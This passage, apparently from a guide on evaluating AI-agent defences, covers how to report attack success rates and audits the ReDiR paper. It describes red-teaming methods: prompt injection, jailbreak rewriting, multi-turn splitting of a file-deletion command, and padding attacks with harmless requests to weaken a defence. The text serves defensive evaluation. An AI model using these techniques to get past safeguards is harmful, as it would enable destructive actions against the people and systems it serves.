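Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than a beta distribution, but it can still be false. It fails if the team started with the applications it expected to be safest, or if the next customer wants to use the filter in an unusually exposed application. If the developers changed the filter after seeing the first four results, the fifth result comes from a different filter and the bound doesn't apply.

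### Whether the prior decides the answer

The predictions for the fifth domain are easy to criticise because a team could get a reassuring result by choosing a prior that gives one. Changing one number in the prior gave upper limits of 22%, 52% and 94% from the same 60 results.

A simulated example from Longjohn and colleagues shows how this can happen without bad intent. They compare two models on three tasks. Model B's true accuracy on the first task is 52.5%, against 50% for model A, and the two are equal on the others. A bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero. A hierarchical model with an informative prior gives an interval that excludes zero, and they present this as the correct conclusion. But that result comes mostly from the prior, which already puts model A's accuracy at about 50% and model B's at about 52.5% on every task. The prior carries as much weight as 4,000 questions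 per task, while the first task has only 200.

Avoiding priors doesn't remove the problem. Pooling the 60 tasks gives nearly the same prediction as a prior under which all domains are practically identical, but leaves that assumption unstated. The meta-analytic prediction interval assumes a bell curve that allows negative ASRs. With an explicit prior, readers can at least see the assumption and change it. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to statistical methods for language research, advises researchers who use Bayesian methods to state their hierarchical model and its priors, and in most cases to justify them.

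The team can also base its prior on how much other defences vary between domains. With CommandSans on, the standard deviation between AgentDojo's four suites was about 10 points for GPT-4o, 5 for Claude and 7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include some sampling error and all come from one defence on the same four suites, so they are only a rough guide. They make a spread of 0.25 points look implausible and fit the middle prior best. Results for ten or twenty defences across many domains would support a much better prior, and defence papers could help by reporting counts for every domain.

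With three or four domains, the objection is right about the width of the interval. The data can show that domains differ, as they do here, but not how badly a defence might do in the next one. They can also make a defence look more consistent than it is. If a filter fails badly in one domain in five, four randomly chosen domains will include none of the weak ones 41% of the time, and any model that estimates the spread from those results will underestimate it.

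Some conclusions don't depend on the prior. All three upper limits for the fifth domain are above 20%, so none of the priors would support a claim that the filter keeps ASR there below 5%. If a claim held only under the first prior, the team would have good reason to test more domains before making it.

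## Reporting a claim of transfer

With the filter on, attacks succeeded on 7 of the 60 tasks in the four held-out domains, 1 in email and 6 in shopping. With it off, they succeeded on 1 task in travel, 9 in chat, 8 in email and 10 in shopping. Suppose the team made ten attempts at each task, counted a task as broken if any attempt succeeded, and saw 20 successes in 600 attempts with the filter on. The team could report this test in several ways that are accurate but misleading.

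| Reporting choice | Sentence in the report | How it misleads | Line that prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages without counts | "ASR was 0% in travel and chat." | Readers can't tell 15 tasks from 1,500. | "0 of 15 tasks in each (95% interval 0% to 21.8%)." |
| Trials given as the sample size | "ASR was 3.3% over 600 trials." | The interval seems to be 2% to 5%, but there were only 60 tasks and attackers broke 7. | "20 of 600 attempts succeeded, on 7 of 60 tasks. Intervals count tasks." |
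| One pooled rate | "Attackers broke 11.7% of held-out tasks." | It hides the 40% in shopping. | A row for each domain, above any average. |
| Missing baseline | "Attackers broke no travel tasks." | They broke only one with the filter off. | "Filter off: 1 of 15." |
| Domain dropped after the results | "Attackers broke 1 of 45 tasks." | The team removed shopping because of its result. | "Domains planned: 4. Reported: 3", with the missing result and the reason. |
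| Excluded runs | "Attackers broke 1 of 10 completed shopping tasks." | On the other five, the agent crashed after the attacker had succeeded. | "15 started, 5 excluded after crashes. Attackers broke 6 of 15 with these included." |
| Best of several checkpoints | "The final filter let attackers break 7 of 60 tasks." | The team tried five checkpoints on these tasks, and the other four did worse. | "Checkpoints run on held-out tasks: 5", with every result. |
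| "Generalises" after one new domain | "The filter generalises to new domains." | The team tested only travel, so it doesn't know how much results vary between domains. | "Held-out domains tested: travel." |

Combining several of these choices can greatly change the result. If 18 of the 20 successful attempts were in shopping, a team that dropped shopping and counted attempts would report 2 successes in 450, or 0.4%.

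The report also has to name the attack and its budget. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven jailbreak safeguards on 100 harmful requests, both separately and stacked. One safeguard, a model that classifies requests and answers, let through 3% of attacks from a search that recombined stock sentences and 19% when another language model rewrote the requests. The rewriting attack tried a median of only 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the search. Reporting a 3% attack success rate for this safeguard would therefore be misleading without the name of the attack.

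Their wording for a result of zero is also worth copying. On Llama 2, none of 300 attacks got past all seven safeguards. They report that they found no successful attack within the stated search budget, and say that this isn't a measured zero.

### Exclusions and missing verdicts

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but report results for only six of the suites: banking, Slack, travel, GitHub, shopping and daily life. They left out AgentDojo's workspace suite because, they report, the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of workspace cases.

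That is a sensible reason, because an agent that gets nothing done can't be hijacked either. But workspace accounts for more than half of AgentDojo's pairs, so excluding it narrows the claim considerably. PIGuard's ASR of 28.0% under adaptive attack applies only to banking, Slack and travel, and isn't directly comparable with an ASR for the whole benchmark. It also provides no evidence about office work, one of the most common uses of agents.

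The exclusion probably raises the average ASR too, which favours the paper's argument that defences are weaker than they look. Readers can allow for this because the exclusion is disclosed. A fuller report would keep the workspace row and give the ASR both for all cases and for those in which the agent completed something. In a suite of 560 cases where the agent completes nothing in 52.9%, 56 successful attacks would give rates of 10% and 21%. The report should also give the share of cases in which the agent completes nothing, with and without each defence, because a defence that breaks the agent raises that share.

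AutoDojo also discloses a rule that each optimised attack must differ from all the attacks the search started with, so against some weak defences the optimised attack does worse than the original fixed one. A real attacker could use either, so the higher of the two ASRs is the relevant one.

Missing verdicts can matter as much as missing runs. The grading model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader counted 167 of those as successful attacks. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. The paper reports the ASR with the second grader's verdicts included, along with the range of values that the missing verdicts allow. With no safeguard, for example, the ASR was 74% and the range was 66% to 75%.

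### Writing down the plan and the departures from it

Several of the faults in the table are hard to detect from a finished report. Readers can't tell whether the team left out a domain or changed a claim to fit the results. Preregistration makes such changes visible, because the team records its hypotheses and planned analysis before the first run and later lists every departure from them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed wanted to know whether different safeguards fail on the same requests. Before their first run, they wrote down their hypotheses and the main pairs of safeguards to compare. They published this document with a dated amendment, and declare two departures from it:

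- They added a pair of safeguards after one of the planned pairs proved unmeasurable, because one of its members let nothing through under the first attack.
- They had planned to test whether the stack refuses harmless requests as often as it would if its members' refusals were independent. They report a broader claim, that these refusals are what limits how many safeguards are worth stacking, and label it as a different statement.

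Readers should treat the added pair and the broader claim as exploratory, since the data may have suggested them, but these departures don't make the results wrong.

The study also records that, before attacking Llama 2, the researchers expected so few successes that most pairs of safeguards would be impossible to compare. This happened for the guard model, but the other six safeguards remained measurable. The researchers also kept a pair of detectors that provided little information, because they judged that removing it after seeing the result would be worse.

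The number of runs belongs in the plan too. The researchers compared each pair of safeguards with a reference level, defined as how closely two runs of the same attack agreed without a safeguard. After two runs on Llama 2, no pair exceeded this level. A third run lowered the level, and eight pairs then exceeded it. A team free to stop at any time might have stopped after two runs and reported that no pair exceeded the level. For their main comparisons, the researchers pooled three runs into a single test instead of reporting the smallest of three p-values.

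A plan kept in the researchers' own repository proves less about when it was written than a plan filed with an independent registry, but it's much better than no plan. A small team can get most of the benefit of registration by sending its written claim to an outsider before it opens the held-out tasks.

Official guidance on benchmark reports is also available, but only at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers language models and agents, and compliance is voluntary. It groups its practices into three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. For a transfer claim, the first stage would cover the written claim and the choice of domains, the second would cover the attacks, judge and excluded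 runs, and the third would cover the counts, intervals and wording. Comments closed on 31 March 2026. The announcement, last updated in February 2026, mentions no final version, so anyone citing the document should check its status first.

### Auditing ReDiR

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* is a good paper to audit because it tests more new domains than most papers and gives the number of tasks in each. Its defence, ReDiR, protects agents from users who split a harmful request over several turns. In the paper's example, a user asks for one function that returns "rm -rf" and another that returns "/", then asks the agent to run the combined command, which would delete the machine's files. Before each action, a trained encoder compresses the conversation so far into eight vectors. The agent's model receives these vectors as extra input, which should make it end the task once the harmful goal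 becomes clear.

The researchers built ReDiR using 55 tasks from the Filesystem domain of the MT-AgentRisk benchmark, then tested it in the other eight domains with three small open models. Measured ASR was at or below 13.3% in every domain, and 0.0% in all eight with Ministral-3-8B. The researchers conclude that ReDiR "transfers to unseen tool domains".

Each percentage published for ReDiR is consistent with only one possible count, and the reconstructed counts add up to the published totals. Each cell below shows the number of successful attacks without and with ReDiR, followed by the Clopper-Pearson interval for the attack success rate (ASR) with ReDiR.

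| Held-out domain | Tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-E4B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notion | 15 | 8 → 0 (0% to 21.8%) | 8 → 1 (0.2% to 31.9%) | 6 → 0 (0% to 21.8%) |
| Terminal | 70 | 46 → 4 (1.6% to 14.0%) | 38 → 8 (5.1% to 21.3%) | 40 → 0 (0% to 5.1%) |
| PostgreSQL | 70 | 23 → 5 (2.4% to 15.9%) | 41 → 4 (1.6% to 14.0%) | 31 → 0 (0% to 5.1%) |
| GitLab | 20 | 17 → 1 (0.1% to 24.9%) | 15 → 1 (0.1% to 24.9%) | 7 → 0 (0% to 16.8%) |
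| OwnCloud | 20 | 20 → 2 (1.2% to 31.7%) | 10 → 0 (0% to 16.8%) | 7 → 0 (0% to 16.8%) |
| Reddit | 40 | 24 → 3 (1.6% to 20.4%) | 26 → 1 (0.1% to 13.2%) | 16 → 0 (0% to 8.8%) |
| Shopping | 30 | 16 → 2 (0.8% to 22.1%) | 25 → 4 (3.8% to 30.7%) | 9 → 0 (0% to 11.6%) |
| Shopping Admin | 30 | 20 → 1 (0.1% to 17.2%) | 24 → 1 (0.1% to 17.2%) | 5 → 0 (0% to 11.6%) |
| All eight | 295 | 174 → 18 (3.7% to 9.5%) | 187 → 20 (4.2% to 10.3%) | 121 → 0 (0% to 1.2%) |

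The 13.3% is 4 successes in 30, so the true ASR for similar shopping tasks could be more than twice as high. None of the 24 single-domain results would support a claim that the ASR is below 5%, even where no attack succeeded.

The pooled intervals are much narrower, and pooling is reasonable here for a claim about these eight domains. With Qwen and Gemma, the ASRs vary between domains by no more than chance would produce if ReDiR worked equally well in all of them. But the intervals are calculated as if the tasks were independent. If the tasks were related closely enough to halve the effective sample size, the upper end of Ministral's interval would rise from 1.2% to 2.5%.

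The baselines are the best part of the evidence. Without ReDiR, at least 30% of attacks succeeded in every combination of model and domain except Ministral in Shopping Admin. The counts don't show which tasks changed outcome, but the reduction in the other 23 combinations is significant under an exact McNemar test however the outcomes are paired. ReDiR almost certainly reduces the success of these attacks outside Filesystem.

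The paper says the ASRs in new domains are close to the ASR in Filesystem, but its Filesystem row includes all 70 tasks, 55 of which were available for building the defence. It doesn't report the 15 reserved tasks separately. Attacks on Gemma succeeded in 9 of the 70 tasks, and any number of those 9 could be among the reserved 15, so the clean in-domain ASR could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. For Qwen, with 2 successes, the range is 0% to 13%. The generalisation gap could therefore be positive or negative.

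This row also contains an unexplained exclusion. The Qwen results for the two rival defences, MAGE and ToolShield, are 46.4% and 66.7%. These match 32 and 46 out of 69 tasks, but no whole number out of 70 gives either percentage. One missing task makes little difference here, but a line on exclusions would have explained it.

Two of the eight domains weren't fully held out. The paper compares 18 versions of ReDiR on 30 harmful tasks, ten each from Filesystem, Terminal and PostgreSQL, and uses the results to choose some settings. For example, it uses eight vectors because that was the smallest number with no successful attacks in any of the three domains. These settings matter a lot, since ASR ranged from 0% to 43.3% across the 18 versions. The paper doesn't say whether the 30 tasks are also in the main test.

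Removing Terminal and PostgreSQL leaves 155 tasks in six domains. The ASR is then 5.8% for Qwen, 5.2% for Gemma and still zero for Ministral, so tuning on those two domains doesn't explain the low ASRs in the other six.

The domains in MT-AgentRisk share parts of their construction, which *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote single-turn harmful tasks from existing benchmarks as multi-turn attacks, using the same list of eight techniques throughout. The Filesystem and Terminal tasks come from the same source benchmark. The agent uses the same browser tool to reach the GitLab, OwnCloud, Reddit, Shopping and Shopping Admin websites.

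ReDiR might therefore have learned to recognise this style of splitting up a request. The wording of the tasks differs a lot between tools (the average similarity is 0.131, where 1 means identical), which is some evidence against simple copying. But the tasks could still share a structure, such as defining a harmless-looking alias in one turn and running it in a later one.

A claim about new tools is based on four held-out tools instead of eight domains. If the tools are exchangeable, the earlier bound applies, and the chance that the next tool has a higher ASR than all four is up to one in five, compared with one in nine for a new domain.

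The paper reports no unnecessary refusals on 50 harmless tasks (20 in Filesystem and 10 each in PostgreSQL, Terminal and Notion). For the three domains other than Filesystem, which have 30 tasks together, the upper limit on the combined rate of unnecessary refusals is 11.6%. The paper reports no harmless tasks on any of the five websites, and it doesn't name the model used for the 50 tasks.

The missing name matters most for Ministral, which has the best security result. With ReDiR, its average action takes 4.31 seconds and its average harmful task takes 4.4 seconds, so it seems to stop after about one action. Without ReDiR, the same calculation gives about 11 actions. These attacks take 3.19 turns on average, and the early turns are meant to look harmless. An agent that stops at the first turn may be reacting to something other than accumulated evidence of harm, and might also stop on legitimate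 work. Its completion rate for legitimate AgentDojo tasks fell only from 56.7% to 54.5%, so it doesn't stop on all legitimate work. But AgentDojo uses different software to run the agent, so the zeros on MT-AgentRisk still need checking against harmless multi-turn tasks in the same domains.

The main test uses the benchmark's fixed attacks. The paper also tries one adaptive attack, which inserts up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful one. On 30 tasks with Qwen, the pooled ASR stayed between 6.7% and 10.0%, and the paper concludes that there is no systematic loss of protection. The pooled rate hides a possible problem on the ten Filesystem tasks, where successful attacks rose from none to two or three whenever the attack inserted harmless requests. Ten tasks are too few to establish a weakness, but this result deserves a larger test.

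Judge errors could also matter at these low rates. Li and colleagues found that their model judge agreed with people on 93.53% of runs. If ReDiR's evaluation used a judge of similar quality, its error rate could be as high as the 6% ASRs for Qwen and Gemma.

ReDiR reduced ASR much less on AgentDojo, a different benchmark, than in the eight held-out domains. ASR fell from 20.7% to 13.1% with Qwen, from 17.1% to 11.8% with Ministral and from 4.1% to 3.5% with Gemma. These are relative reductions of 37%, 31% and 15%, compared with about 90% or more in the held-out domains. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, not harmful requests from the user, so transfer to it is harder. Most of the attacks that succeeded without ReDiR would probably still succeed with it, although the paper describes the result as generalising to AgentDojo.

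The strongest claim these data support is: "On 295 fixed multi-turn attack tasks in eight MT-AgentRisk domains not used for training, ReDiR reduced ASR from 59.0% to 6.1% with Qwen3.5-9B, from 63.4% to 6.8% with Gemma-4-E4B and from 41.0% to 0.0% with Ministral-3-8B." The next sentence should say that two of the domains influenced the settings and that false refusals were checked in only three. The result is still substantial and better supported than most claims of transfer, but it doesn't establish a low ASR in each domain, or any ASR for tools outside the benchmark.

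### A model table and wording for each level of claim

The team's own results could look like this, with invented figures for banking and for legitimate work:

| Domain | Used to build the filter? | Tasks attacked | Broken, filter off | Broken, filter on | 95% interval, filter on | Legitimate tasks completed, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Yes, other tasks | 40 | 24 | 2 | 0.6% to 16.9% | 28 → 27 of 30 |
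| Travel | No | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0% to 21.8% | 27 → 26 of 30 |
| Chat | No | 15 | 9 | 0 | 0% to 21.8% | 28 → 26 of 30 |
| Email | No | 15 | 8 | 1 | 0.2% to 31.9% | 29 → 27 of 30 |
| Shopping | No | 15 | 10 | 6 | 16.3% to 67.7% | 25 → 16 of 30 |

A note under the table could read: "Attackers knew how the filter works and made ten attempts per task. Their budget was the same in every domain, with the filter on or off. A task counts as broken if any attempt succeeded. Programs scored every attempt, and two people checked every success and 100 randomly chosen failures. Intervals are Clopper-Pearson and treat tasks as independent; no two tasks share an attacker goal. The team froze the filter before running any held-out task and ran only one version. It excluded no runs and reports results for every planned domain."

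The wording can then go as far as the evidence for each claim:

| Level of claim | Evidence needed | Wording for this test |
|---|---|---|
| These tasks | Counts with the filter on and off | "Attackers broke 7 of 60 held-out tasks with the filter on and 28 with it off." |
| Similar tasks in a named domain | Independent tasks, an adequate baseline and an interval | "The filter reduced successful attacks in chat. The 95% interval for ASR on similar chat tasks is 0% to 21.8%." |
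| Protection nearly as good as in-domain | An interval for the loss that stays below a margin set in advance | "The result is inconclusive. ASR in chat could be up to 16 points higher than in banking, and the margin was 10." |
| Several named domains | An adequate test in each | "The filter reduced successful attacks in chat and email. In shopping, attackers still broke 6 of 15 tasks and the agent completed less legitimate work. Too few attacks succeeded in travel without the filter to test it there." |
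| Untested domains | Many domains, drawn at random from a described population | "These results don't support a limit on ASR in other domains." |

Only the last level justifies saying that a defence "generalises to new domains" without naming them. Suppose a company draws 20 of its tool integrations at random and establishes that the ASR is below 5% in every one. It could then write, "With 95% confidence, ASR is below 5% in at least 86% of our integrations." Establishing the result for all 20 would take at least 72 independent tasks per integration, or 1,440 in total, even if every attack failed.
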